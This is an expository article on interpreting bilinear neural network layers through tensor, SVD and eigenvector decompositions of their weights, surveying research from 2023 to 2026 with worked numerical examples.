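# Matrix and tensor decompositions of bilinear network weights

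## Bilinear layers, their weights and the singular value decomposition

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that sends its input through two matrices separately, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and sends the product through a third matrix. Unlike most network layers, it contains no fixed nonlinear function, so a single three-way table of numbers can describe everything it computes. Mathematicians have good methods for splitting tables of numbers into simpler parts, the best known being the singular value decomposition (SVD). Since 2023 a small group of researchers has been applying such methods to the weights of trained networks, the numbers that training adjusts, to work out what the networks compute without running any data through them. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that a person can understand.

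### From the multilayer perceptron to the bilinear layer

A neural network handles its input as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 brightness values. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer turns such a vector x into a new one. It first multiplies x by a matrix W, so each entry of Wx is a weighted sum of the entries of x. These sums are the layer's hidden units, or neurons. The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each hidden unit separately. The standard choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Finally, the layer multiplies the result by a second matrix P to produce the output.

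Networks use an activation function between layers because applying two matrices in a row is the same as applying their product, since P(Wx) = (PW)x. Without activation functions, a hundred layers would still compute only one weighted sum of the inputs per output.

*Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a different kind of layer, with two input matrices, W and V. The layer applies the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, to Vx and multiplies the result entry by entry with Wx, which carries the content. Each sigmoid value controls how much of the matching entry of Wx passes through, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1, so the layer is called a gated linear unit (GLU). In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, the layer computes P((Wx) * σ(Vx)), where * is the element-wise product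 and σ is the gate's activation function.

Removing σ gives the bilinear layer, P((Wx) * (Vx)). Dauphin and colleagues also tested this version, which they credited to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. On a large language-modelling benchmark, it performed between a purely linear network and the gated one.

It may look as if nothing nonlinear is left. But take a hidden unit whose W-branch computes x1 + x2 and whose V-branch computes x1 − x2. The product is x1² − x2², which is not a weighted sum of the inputs. Doubling x doubles each branch and so quadruples the output. (Many layers also add constants, called biases, to their weighted sums. The formulas here leave them out, and appending a constant 1 to x brings them back.)

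Gated layers are now standard. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several of them in a transformer. One variant, SwiGLU, uses a smooth function called Swish in the gate and was later adopted in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families of language models (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). In Shazeer's pre-training comparison, the bilinear layer beat the ungated layers and fell slightly short of SwiGLU. There is no settled explanation of why gating helps. Shazeer attributed it to "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. The bilinear layer is relevant to interpretability because it is the widely used SwiGLU layer with the Swish function removed.

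### Tensors, singular values and eigenvalues

Locating an entry takes one index in a vector, two in a matrix (row and column), and three in a third-order tensor. A third-order tensor can be pictured as a stack of matrices, called slices. The tensor B of a bilinear layer has one slice per output, and the entry in row j and column k of a slice is the weight on the product of inputs j and k in that output. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has a tensor of about 134 million entries. That is too many to read one by one, so we need a way to break the tensor into a few pieces worth examining.

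For a matrix, SVD does this. It writes any matrix as a sum of terms, each of which has an input direction, an output direction and a non-negative weight called a singular value. A term measures how much of the input lies along its input direction, multiplies by the singular value, and puts the result along its output direction. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Here is a small case:

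```
| 3  -1 |     | 2  -2 |     |  1   1 |
| 1  -3 |  =  | 2  -2 |  +  | -1  -1 |
```

The matrix on the left turns the input (1, −1) into (4, 4), which is four times as long and points along (1, 1). It turns (1, 1) into (2, −2), which is twice as long and points along (1, −1). The singular values are therefore 4 and 2, and the two matrices on the right are the two terms. Every other input is a weighted sum of (1, −1) and (1, 1), so these two results determine the matrix's output for every input.

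The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero terms in its SVD, here two. Truncation means keeping only the largest terms. If one keeps just the first term above, the error for an input of length 1 is at most 2, the singular value of the dropped term, and no other rank-one matrix has a smaller worst-case error. Truncation saves little for a 2-by-2 matrix, but for a 512-by-512 matrix that ten terms approximate closely, it leaves ten pairs of directions to examine instead of 262,144 numbers. Whether trained networks have such weights must be tested empirically, because SVD can be applied to any matrix, including one of random numbers.

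Eigendecomposition is the corresponding tool for a symmetric matrix, one that stays the same when rows and columns trade places. A single set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, now serves for both input and output. The matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips each of them, and the factor, called the eigenvalue, can be negative. Take

```
Q = | 1  2 |
    | 2  1 |
```

It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so its eigenvalues are 3 and −1. Symmetric matrices matter here because, for any one output direction of a bilinear layer, the output is a quadratic expression x^T Q x with a symmetric Q. With the Q above, that expression is x1² + 4·x1·x2 + x2². Rewritten in terms of the eigenvectors it becomes

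3·(x1 + x2)²/2 − (x1 − x2)²/2

and the mixed term x1·x2 has gone. What remains is easy to describe: the output goes up with the square of the inputs' sum and down with the square of their difference. SVD applied to the same matrix gives singular values 3 and 1 and moves the minus sign into one of the directions, which is less handy for someone who wants to know what raises a score and what lowers it.

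Third-order tensors are harder to decompose than matrices. Kolda and Bader (2009), in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, describe two extensions of the SVD to higher orders, the polyadic (CP) and Tucker decompositions, but neither keeps all the convenient properties of the matrix case. Finding the smallest number of terms that a CP decomposition needs is NP-hard (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*), meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general.

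### Features, and what the weights might add

In interpretability research, a feature is a direction or pattern in a network's internal values that appears to represent something a person can name. The definition is loose, as Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) acknowledge about their own usage in *Weight-based Decomposition*. Features seldom correspond to single neurons. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that are not quite at right angles and so overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

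Researchers usually separate overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder. They run a large collection of text through a model, record the vectors at some point inside it (the activations), and train a small auxiliary network to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. The autoencoder is called sparse because it uses only a few directions for each vector. When the method works, the dictionary entries correspond to recognisable things, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. SVD can play a similar role, and *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) treats it as a linear autoencoder, the simplest kind.

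A dictionary of this sort leaves two gaps, and weight-based analysis aims at both.

Methods that list a network's features describe "which features are present, not how they are formed" (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers have tried to explain how features are formed using gradients, which approximate the layer near one input at a time, or transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input and so bypass its weights. In a bilinear layer, the weights themselves give the strength with which any two input features combine into an output feature.

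Activations also depend on the dataset, so a mechanism that its inputs never trigger leaves no trace in them. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond stamped on a tenth of the images, all relabelled as 9. Comparing the weight tensors from before and after the continued training reveals the change and points to the output for 9, while comparing the network's behaviour on clean images does not.

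Analysing weights seems to reduce the dependence on data rather than remove it. The weights determine what a layer does with any input but not which inputs it will receive, so a large term in a decomposition may correspond to a direction that real inputs rarely take. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues need no dataset for their comparison, but they do average over an assumed Gaussian distribution of inputs. For deep models, Pearce and colleagues take the output directions they want to explain from sparse autoencoders, which are trained on data.

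### How the idea arose

The practice of interpreting networks through their weights predates bilinear layers. By 2021, researchers had traced curve detectors through the weights of image networks. Others had noticed that SVD of a transformer's weight matrices often yields interpretable directions. MLP layers were harder to interpret this way because SVD of W or P alone ignores the activation function between them.

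In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023), Lee Sharkey, then at Conjecture, proposed changing the layer instead of the method used to interpret it. The note shows that a bilinear layer can be expressed using only linear operations and a third-order tensor, and then uses this result in an existing theory of transformers. It contains no experiments.

A transformer alternates attention layers, whose heads move information from one position in a text to another, with MLP layers, which work on each position separately. Each layer adds its result to a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, uses this fact to multiply out the equations of a one-layer network that has only attention. The result is a sum of separate paths from the input to the prediction. One path takes a token's embedding (the vector that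 stands for a word or piece of a word) straight to the output, and each head adds another path. The framework left out MLP layers, which hold around two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because a sum inside an activation function can't be multiplied out.

With a bilinear layer one can. The vector that arrives at the layer is the embedding plus whatever the heads have added to it, and both W and V act on that same sum. Sharkey multiplied the two sums and got four groups of terms:

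- the embedding through W times the embedding through V, with no attention involved
- a head's output through W times the embedding through V
- the embedding through W times a head's output through V
- a head's output through W times a head's output through V, for every pairing of heads

In a model with twelve heads, the last group alone has 144 members. These terms give the whole one-layer transformer when added to the direct path and the paths through the heads. The expression still contains a nonlinear function, because each head uses a softmax to set how much it takes from each position. The formula treats those amounts as given. Sharkey left the expressions for two or more layers as "lengthy exercises for the reader".

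Sharkey labeled the rest of the note as more speculative. If the number of features a network can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, nobody will be able to list them all. But a person can understand a computer program by reading its code, without listing every possible input. Sharkey hoped that the rules by which a bilinear layer builds output features from pairs of input features could serve as that code. He suggested starting with the largest entries of B, or with a higher-order SVD, which extends SVD to tensors by first flattening them into matrices. He also suggested treating one branch of the layer as a set of modifications to the other, and looking for the features it modifies most. He left these ideas to be tested in future experiments.

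The first experiments came a year later, when Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and Alice Rigg presented *Weight-based Decomposition* at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They took the eigendecomposition of the matrix for one output at a time, such as the score for the digit 3, in small image classifiers and, more tentatively, in a small language model trained on children's stories. Sharkey and José Oramas then joined them for the longer *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025. It added larger language models and a way of connecting the decomposition to features from sparse autoencoders. The field has stayed small, and in their 2026 survey Tarasov and colleagues found only a handful of interpretability papers that study this kind of tensor structure.

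## Why an activation function blocks decomposition and a bilinear layer does not

A few lines of algebra combine the three weight matrices of a bilinear layer into the tensor B. Each step requires that the layer have no activation function, so the derivation also shows where the same tools fail on an ordinary layer.

### From three matrices to one tensor

Start with one hidden unit. Let w be its row of W and v its row of V, and treat both as column vectors. The unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, w^T x and v^T x. Transposing a single number leaves it unchanged, so w^T x equals x^T w, and

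(w^T x)(v^T x) = x^T (w v^T) x

The square matrix in the bracket on the right is the outer product of w and v, with w_j·v_k in row j and column k. Multiplying everything out gives the sum of w_j·v_k·x_j·x_k over all pairs of inputs. Each entry is therefore the unit's weight on one product of two inputs, and no entry depends on x.

Take the unit with branches x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which computes x1² − x2². Here w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), so

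```
w v^T = | 1  -1 |
        | 1  -1 |
```

and x^T (w v^T) x = x1² − x1·x2 + x2·x1 − x2². The two mixed terms cancel and x1² − x2² remains.

P then adds up the hidden units with weights of its own. Each unit contributes a matrix, and adding expressions of the form x^T (...) x amounts to adding the matrices inside them. For output i, with h running over the hidden units,

B_ijk = sum over h of P_ih · W_hj · V_hk

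output i = sum over j and k of B_ijk · x_j · x_k

Pearce and colleagues get the same tensor by first defining it for the hidden units and then multiplying by P. For a direction u in the output space, the sum of the slices of B, weighted by the entries of u, is the interaction matrix Q. The eigenvectors of Q describe the output along u.

B is much larger than the layer it comes from. With 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 512 outputs, the three matrices hold about 3.1 million weights, while B has 134 million entries. B contains no information that the matrices lack, and in practice nobody needs to store it whole. It is useful because it sums over the hidden units, indexed by h, and so relates inputs directly to outputs.

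### The symmetric part and the function

The cancellation in the example happens in every bilinear layer. Since x_j·x_k is the same number as x_k·x_j, the output depends only on the sum of the entries at (j, k) and (k, j), however that sum splits between them. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + M^T)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − M^T)/2, which changes sign when rows and columns trade places. For the example,

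```
| 1  -1 |     | 1   0 |     | 0  -1 |
| 1  -1 |  =  | 0  -1 |  +  | 1   0 |
```

The antisymmetric part A never affects the output. Since x^T A x is a number, it equals its own transpose, x^T A^T x, which is −x^T A x, so it must be zero. We can therefore replace every slice of B with its symmetric part without changing the layer's behaviour. This also gives every slice the symmetry that eigendecomposition needs.

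So the symmetric tensor fixes the function. The function also fixes the symmetric tensor, by an identity called polarisation. Write q(x) = x^T S x for a symmetric matrix S and expand q(x + y):

x^T S y = ½ [q(x + y) − q(x) − q(y)]

The right-hand side contains only outputs of the function. Setting input j to 1 and all others to 0 gives the diagonal entry S_jj. Setting inputs j and k both to 1, subtracting the two single-input outputs from the result, and halving gives S_jk. For x1² − x2², the outputs at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 1, −1 and 0, so the off-diagonal entry is ½(0 − 1 + 1) = 0, which matches the matrix above.

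For a bilinear layer with 512 inputs and no biases, the outputs on 131,328 test vectors (one for each input alone and one for each pair of inputs) determine the output on every other vector. No finite list of tests does that for ReLU layers in general. For any such list, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(x1 − c), with c larger than every value of x1 on the list, is zero on every test but grows without limit as x1 increases past c. Adding this unit to the layer therefore changes the function without changing any of the test results.

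Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use polarisation for polynomials of any degree, which lets them compare networks by their tensors without a dataset. Comparing W and V directly would not work, because very different matrices can compute the same function. For example, the single hidden unit (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) gives x1² − x2². So do two hidden units that compute x1·x1 and x2·x2, if P gives them the weights 1 and −1. The two networks have the same symmetric matrix despite having different numbers of hidden units.

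### Biases

With biases b and c on its two weighted sums, one hidden unit becomes

(w^T x + b)(v^T x + c) = (w^T x)(v^T x) + (c·w + b·v)^T x + b·c

which has a quadratic part, a linear part and a constant. All three fit into one quadratic expression if one puts a 1 in front of the input, giving the lifted input (1, x), and puts each bias in front of its row of weights. The symmetric matrix gains a first row and a first column. Its corner entry holds the constant, and the rest of the new row and column holds the linear weights, half in each.

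For example, add 2 to the first branch of the earlier unit. The product (x1 + x2 + 2)(x1 − x2) is x1² − x2² + 2·x1 − 2·x2, and its matrix, with rows and columns in the order 1, x1, x2, is

```
|  0   1  -1 |
|  1   1   0 |
| -1   0  -1 |
```

A bias added after P goes into the corner entry of the matrix. The derivation stays the same, but the components become a little harder to interpret because a direction in the lifted space can mix the constant with actual inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained most of their models without biases and found that this did not hurt performance.

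### What ReLU breaks

If an activation function replaces the second branch, the hidden unit becomes ReLU(w^T x), which is zero for half of all possible inputs. A polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere, but ReLU is not, so no polynomial matches it. Therefore, no finite table of weights on products of inputs can reproduce the layer.

Smooth activation functions do no better. The Swish function in SwiGLU layers, for instance, has the expansion

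Swish(z) = z/2 + z²/4 − z⁴/48 + ...

with no last term. For a layer with 512 inputs, the fourth-order term alone needs a table of about 69 billion weights for each output, and the series converges only when z lies between −π and π. In a SwiGLU layer, Swish(v^T x) multiplies w^T x, so the first term is half the product that a bilinear layer computes. The bilinear layer is thus a fair approximation to SwiGLU (up to that factor) when the gate's inputs are close to zero, and a poor one when they are large.

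In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues describe two obstacles to analysing weights: these interactions of all orders, and the way an activation function ties the analysis to individual neurons. If a layer were P(Wx), any rotation of the hidden vector could be undone in P. ReLU prevents this. For example, it turns hidden values of (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the values are first rotated by half a turn to (−1, 1), ReLU gives (0, 1), and undoing the rotation gives (0, −1) instead of (1, 0).

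SVD writes Wx as a sum of terms, one for each singular direction. These directions usually mix many hidden units, so using them requires rotating the hidden space. ReLU(a + b) does not generally equal ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), so the terms do not stay separate after the activation.

The hidden units of a bilinear layer can't be freely rotated either, because the element-wise product also acts on each unit separately. The analysis still works because B no longer contains the hidden units, only inputs and outputs. Ordinary matrix multiplication can express these in a new set of directions, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

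A layer with an activation function is even harder to analyze in terms of features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) notes that interpretable features typically combine "extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity to account for". Tracing a feature through an MLP layer then produces either an unmanageably large circuit or one that doesn't separate what the layer does on a particular input from what it does in general.

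A small example shows how far the SVD of the weights can be from the function. Suppose a layer has the two hidden units ReLU(10·x1 − 100) and ReLU(x2), P adds them, and both inputs always lie between −5 and 5. The input weights are

```
W = | 10  0 |
    |  0  1 |
```

with singular values 10 and 1. The top input direction is x1, by a factor of ten. But 10·x1 − 100 never rises above −50, so the first unit is always off and the layer computes ReLU(x2). The direction that SVD puts first has no effect at all. Someone who kept only the top term, as truncation recommends, would delete x2 and end up with a layer that outputs zero for every input.

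The bias causes this problem, but including it in the matrix, as with the lifted input, doesn't solve it. The rows become (−100, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with singular values of about 100.5 and 1, so the dead unit's singular value is now about 100 times the other's. This happens because SVD measures the size of the weights and ignores whether the sum is positive, which determines ReLU's output.

B cannot contain a dead component of this kind. If a quadratic expression is zero for all inputs between −5 and 5, it is zero everywhere, and its symmetric matrix is zero too. A large entry in the symmetric tensor therefore changes the output somewhere in that range, although real data may rarely include those inputs.

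### W and V on their own

In *Weight-based interpretability*, a short web summary of their work, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues write that techniques such as SVD become meaningful for bilinear layers because they no longer ignore the activation function. This holds for B but not for W or V alone, so someone who trained a bilinear model and then took the SVD of W would gain very little.

Suppose the two hidden units compute (2·x1)·x1 and x2·x2:

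```
W = | 2  0 |     V = | 1  0 |
    | 0  1 |         | 0  1 |
```

The top singular direction of W is x1. Multiplying the second row of W by 10 and dividing the second row of V by 10 leaves the function the same for every input, because the second unit computes (10·x2)·(x2/10), which is still x2². But the singular values of W are now 10 and 2, and the top direction is x2. In B, the factors 10 and 1/10 multiply each other and cancel.

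Tensor theory also describes this freedom. Each hidden unit is one term of a polyadic (CP) decomposition of the unsymmetrised B, and Tarasov and colleagues note that such a decomposition is at best unique up to the scaling and order of its parts. In practice, training often restricts the scaling. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes the two rows of a unit towards equal length, because for a fixed product of the lengths, the sum of their squares is smallest when the lengths are equal. The SVD of a trained W is therefore less arbitrary than the example suggests.

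The SVD of W still captures only one of the two factors in each product. For example, a unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x1·x2. The SVD of W finds x1 but does not show that x1 has no effect when x2 is zero.

ReLU layers have the same freedom of scale. Because ReLU(10z) equals 10·ReLU(z), we can multiply a row of W and its bias by 10 and divide the matching column of P by 10 without changing the function. The singular values of W therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

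### What SVD can find in ordinary transformers

The SVD of ordinary weights still limits how much removing a term can change the output. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so removing a term with singular value s from W moves the hidden vector by at most s times the length of the input. The output moves by at most that amount times the largest singular value of P. A small singular value therefore guarantees a small effect, provided P is not large, but a large singular value does not guarantee a large effect, as x1 showed.

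Unlike W, P is not followed by an activation function within the layer, so its SVD exactly describes the directions in which the layer can write its output. The SVD does not show which inputs cause the layer to write in those directions.

One can also analyze a ReLU layer region by region. Each input turns some hidden units on and the rest off, and while that pattern holds, the layer is linear up to a constant. Its matrix is the product of P and a copy of W in which the rows of the inactive units are set to zero. In the example above, this matrix contains only x2 when x2 is positive, so its SVD gives the right answer. But one needs an input to know which matrix to use. A layer with 2,048 hidden units has 2^2048 conceivable patterns, and although not all of them can occur, far too many do to list.

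Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, takes a related approach to whole language models, including Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. For a given input text, Golden computes a linear system that closely reproduces the model's predicted output vector, then takes the SVD of that system. Each text needs its own linear system, so each SVD describes only how the model handles that text.

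*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) proves that most modern architectures have a nonlinear SVD that leaves their input-output behaviour unchanged. This SVD rewrites the network as a nonlinear map from which one can recover the input, followed by a linear layer. However, it does not decompose the nonlinear map, which is the part an interpretability researcher would want to take apart.

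Early evidence that SVD is useful on ordinary weights came from Beren Millidge and Sid Black, who reported in 2022 that singular vectors of a transformer's attention and MLP matrices often correspond to clusters of related words. They found the words by multiplying a singular vector by the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final vector into a score for each possible next token, and taking the highest-scoring tokens. Random matrices gave no such clusters, so the clusters must come from training.

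Attention matrices are easier to decompose. An attention head scores each pair of positions by multiplying the vector at one position by a query matrix and the vector at the other by a key matrix, then taking the dot product of the results. Because there is no activation function between the two matrices, they can be merged into a single matrix whose SVD covers the entire score, up to the softmax. Bilinear layers bring this property to MLPs. Even for attention, however, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) found that researchers had assumed without "sound justification" that singular vectors reveal features, and set out to explain why and when they do.

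The most prominent recent work on MLPs is Xue and Andrzejak's *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026), an ICML spotlight paper. They decompose the projection matrices of MLP layers into "detector-effector units". In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the matrix's input, and its partner determines what the matrix adds to its output in response. A second step, Subspace Contribution Analysis, measures how much each unit contributes to the model's predictions. They report that, on GPT-2 models, the method identifies the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network, such as sparse autoencoders.

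The speed is plausible because SVD needs no training. The units are faithful to the weights, but this is true of the SVD of any matrix, so it doesn't show that a unit describes a step of the layer's computation. A unit from the first matrix ends just before the activation function and a unit from the second begins just after it, so neither runs from the layer's input to its output. Measured contributions to predictions are better evidence that a unit matters, but they depend on the inputs used to measure them.

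Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, also decompose the two MLP matrices separately, leaving the activation function between them, and decompose the attention matrices too. They use data to determine which directions matter, giving each singular direction in an MLP matrix a coefficient between 0 and 1. At 1, the direction carries the signal from the original prompt, and at 0 it carries the signal from a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer. An optimiser then lowers as many coefficients as it can while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones.

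On standard tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she", a sparse set of singular directions across attention heads and MLPs was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour closely. Changing the strength of particular directions also changed the predictions. These results show that some singular directions matter causally on those tasks, but they do not support picking directions by singular value, which an analysis from weights alone would have to do.

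*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google language model with gated MLP layers, whose "up", "gate" and "down" matrices correspond to W, V and P. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns, took the SVD of every block and kept the top two terms. Then they ran text through the model, measured the share of a layer's output, by squared length, that lay along each output direction, and subtracted the share for a random direction. On the down matrix of layer 12, this difference was 0.122 for directions from the blocks and 0.015 for directions from the SVD of the whole matrix.

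That comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of ordinary SVD. The scores appear to be averages over directions, and the default settings give 36 directions for this matrix. Directions from a single SVD are at right angles to each other, so their shares add up to at most 1 and average at most 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different blocks can overlap and count the same part of the output many times, and they must do so to average 0.122. Manvi and Tajreen write that "energy lift is not human meaning" and do not claim that a high score makes a direction interpretable.

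They also tested how well reading a singular vector as a list of words predicts its effect on the model's output. They added each output direction to the model's running total and compared the resulting change in next-token scores with the scores that the unembedding assigns to the direction. For MLP layers, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers and about 0.91 in the last layer. The word list is therefore a good guide to a direction's effect near the end of the model but close to useless in the early layers, presumably because so many later layers transform the signal before it reaches the output.

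The up matrix is the closest thing in Gemma to one branch of a bilinear layer, and Manvi and Tajreen found that its raw weights failed their tests. The matrix passed in all 26 layers after they built the gate into it, by default by multiplying each row by its gate's average activation on their text. These passes are weak evidence, since the pass marks were lower for the adjusted matrices and the software tried several variants and kept the best one that passed. The failure of the raw weights is more informative, and it is expected from the algebra because W without its gate is only half of the computation. The average gate has to be computed from data, and it hides how the gate opens and closes from one token to the next. In a bilinear layer, the second branch is another weight matrix, and B contains its exact product with the first.

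## Eigenvectors for one chosen output

The field's main method is to explain a layer one output direction at a time, using the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix Q. Pearce and colleagues introduced this method, and several papers have since built on it.

### The method

Given a bilinear layer with trained weights, the method has five steps:

1. Choose an output direction u, which assigns a weight to each of the layer's outputs. To explain a classifier's score for the digit 3, for example, use the weights with which the classifier computes that score from the layer's outputs.
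2. Multiply each slice of B by its entry of u and add up the results. The sum is the interaction matrix Q.
3. Replace Q with its symmetric part, (Q + Q^T)/2, which leaves the output unchanged.
4. Compute the eigenvalues λ_i of Q and its eigenvectors v_i, each scaled to length 1.
5. Sort the eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues, ignoring the sign, and examine the first few.

Step 4 always works because of the spectral theorem: every symmetric matrix of real numbers has real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The matrix and the output along u are then

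Q = sum over i of λ_i · v_i v_i^T

x^T Q x = sum over i of λ_i · (v_i · x)²

The dot product v_i · x measures how much of the input lies along v_i. The sum equals the layer's output along u exactly for every input, as long as no terms are dropped.

The formula contains only squares, although a bilinear layer multiplies different inputs together. Sharkey had shown that the output is a sum over pairs of input features, so three active features give three squares and three cross terms. The eigenvectors are directions for which the cross terms vanish. To see why, write the input as a sum of eigenvectors, x = a_1·v_1 + a_2·v_2 + ..., where a_i is v_i · x. The cross term between the first two is

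2·a_1·a_2 · (v_1^T Q v_2)

Since Q only rescales v_2, the bracket equals λ_2 · (v_1 · v_2), which is zero because the eigenvectors are perpendicular. For a layer with 512 inputs, 131,328 distinct products become at most 512 squares. We can compute each eigenvector's contribution to the output separately, whereas the effect of x1 in a product x1·x2 depends on x2.

### What truncation keeps

The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so the guarantee for truncated SVD applies here. Keeping the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the closest rank-k matrix to Q. A large negative eigenvalue changes the output as much as a large positive one. If the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and −2, the best choice of two is 3 and −2, which gives an error of at most 1 for an input of length 1, while keeping 3 and 1 would allow an error of 2.

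The closest matrix does not always give the closest outputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the choice of metric determines which differences between weights count, and they derive the metric for Gaussian inputs. For a single quadratic output without biases, it gives a simple formula. If truncation drops eigenvalues μ_1, μ_2 and so on, and the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error of the output is

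2·(μ_1² + μ_2² + ...) + (μ_1 + μ_2 + ...)²

Truncation by magnitude makes the first part of the error as small as possible but ignores the second. Suppose it drops a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1 each. Their squares add up to 1, but the eigenvalues add up to 10, so the mean squared error is 2 + 100 = 102. The truncated output is too low by 10 on average, which accounts for 100 of the 102, so adding 10 back reduces the error to 2. A long tail of small eigenvalues with the same sign can therefore matter more than it appears to in a plot of the eigenvalues.

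Ranking by eigenvalue also ignores which inputs the layer receives. For their first image classifiers, Pearce and colleagues also ranked eigenvectors by their average contribution on real images. The eigenvector with the highest average contribution often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue, so the two rankings roughly agreed for these classifiers.

### The product of two inputs

The simplest case with two different inputs is the output x1·x2. Its symmetric matrix splits the weight of 1 between the two off-diagonal entries:

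```
Q = |  0   1/2 |
    | 1/2   0  |
```

The matrix sends (1, 1) to (1/2, 1/2) and (1, −1) to (−1/2, 1/2), so its eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2. With the eigenvectors scaled to length 1, the formula gives

x1·x2 = (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4

| Input (x1, x2) | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
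| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

For inputs of 0 and 1, the output is a logical AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The positive term alone would give 0.25 when just one input is 1. The negative term cancels this 0.25 and is zero when both inputs are 1. Truncating this matrix to one eigenvector would therefore break the AND, and the eigenvalues are equal in magnitude, so they give no reason to keep one eigenvector over the other.

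Pearce and colleagues found a pair like this in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One output feature becomes active when a negation word such as "not" appears in a context that favours negative words such as "bad". Its interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, so looking only at what raises the feature would miss half of the mechanism.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) notes that the symmetric matrix of each hidden unit has rank at most two, so the unit computes a signed sum of two squares. If the unit's rows of W and V are scaled to the same length, the eigenvectors point along the sum and difference of the rows. One eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, unless the rows are parallel, which leaves only one square.

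In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. Its bilinear convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image and have no output matrix P, so each output channel is a single hidden unit. With one channel as u, they found only two nonzero eigenvalues and concluded that single channels are not an informative choice. But a single hidden unit gives that count whatever the layer has learned. For the same reason, keeping two eigenvectors per channel is guaranteed to preserve the agent's performance, as they observed. They also found that the agent took longer to solve mazes with only one eigenvector per channel, which is more informative because the algebra does not determine how much the smaller term matters.

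### Squares ignore the sign

An eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 1 contributes (x1 − x2)²/2 to the output. This squared term is 0.5 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 1), whereas an AND would be true only for (1, 1). Pearce and colleagues compare the term to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. In an image model, such an eigenvector has positive weights on some pixels and negative weights on others. An image that is bright in only one of these regions gives a large contribution, but brightness in both cancels out.

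A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for an input and its negative, which Dooms and colleagues call antipodal symmetry. This suits concepts that the network represents equally well by a direction or its opposite, but it prevents the layer from computing even a function as simple as x1. Including a constant in the input removes this limitation. For example, (x1 + 1)² is 4 when x1 is 1 and 0 when x1 is −1. Pearce and colleagues mostly left biases out but found them important for some toy tasks.

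Dooms and colleagues also argue that squared units are far more selective than ordinary ones. They compare how often v · x and (v · x)² exceed the same cut-off for a random input x of length 1. With 1,024 dimensions and a cut-off of 1/2, the squared unit exceeds it about 10^56 times less often. Most of this difference comes from using the same cut-off for both, because (v · x)² exceeds 1/2 only when v · x is above about 0.71 or below about −0.71. If the ordinary unit's cut-off were raised to 0.71, the squared unit would exceed its cut-off twice as often as the ordinary one, because large negative values of v · x count too.

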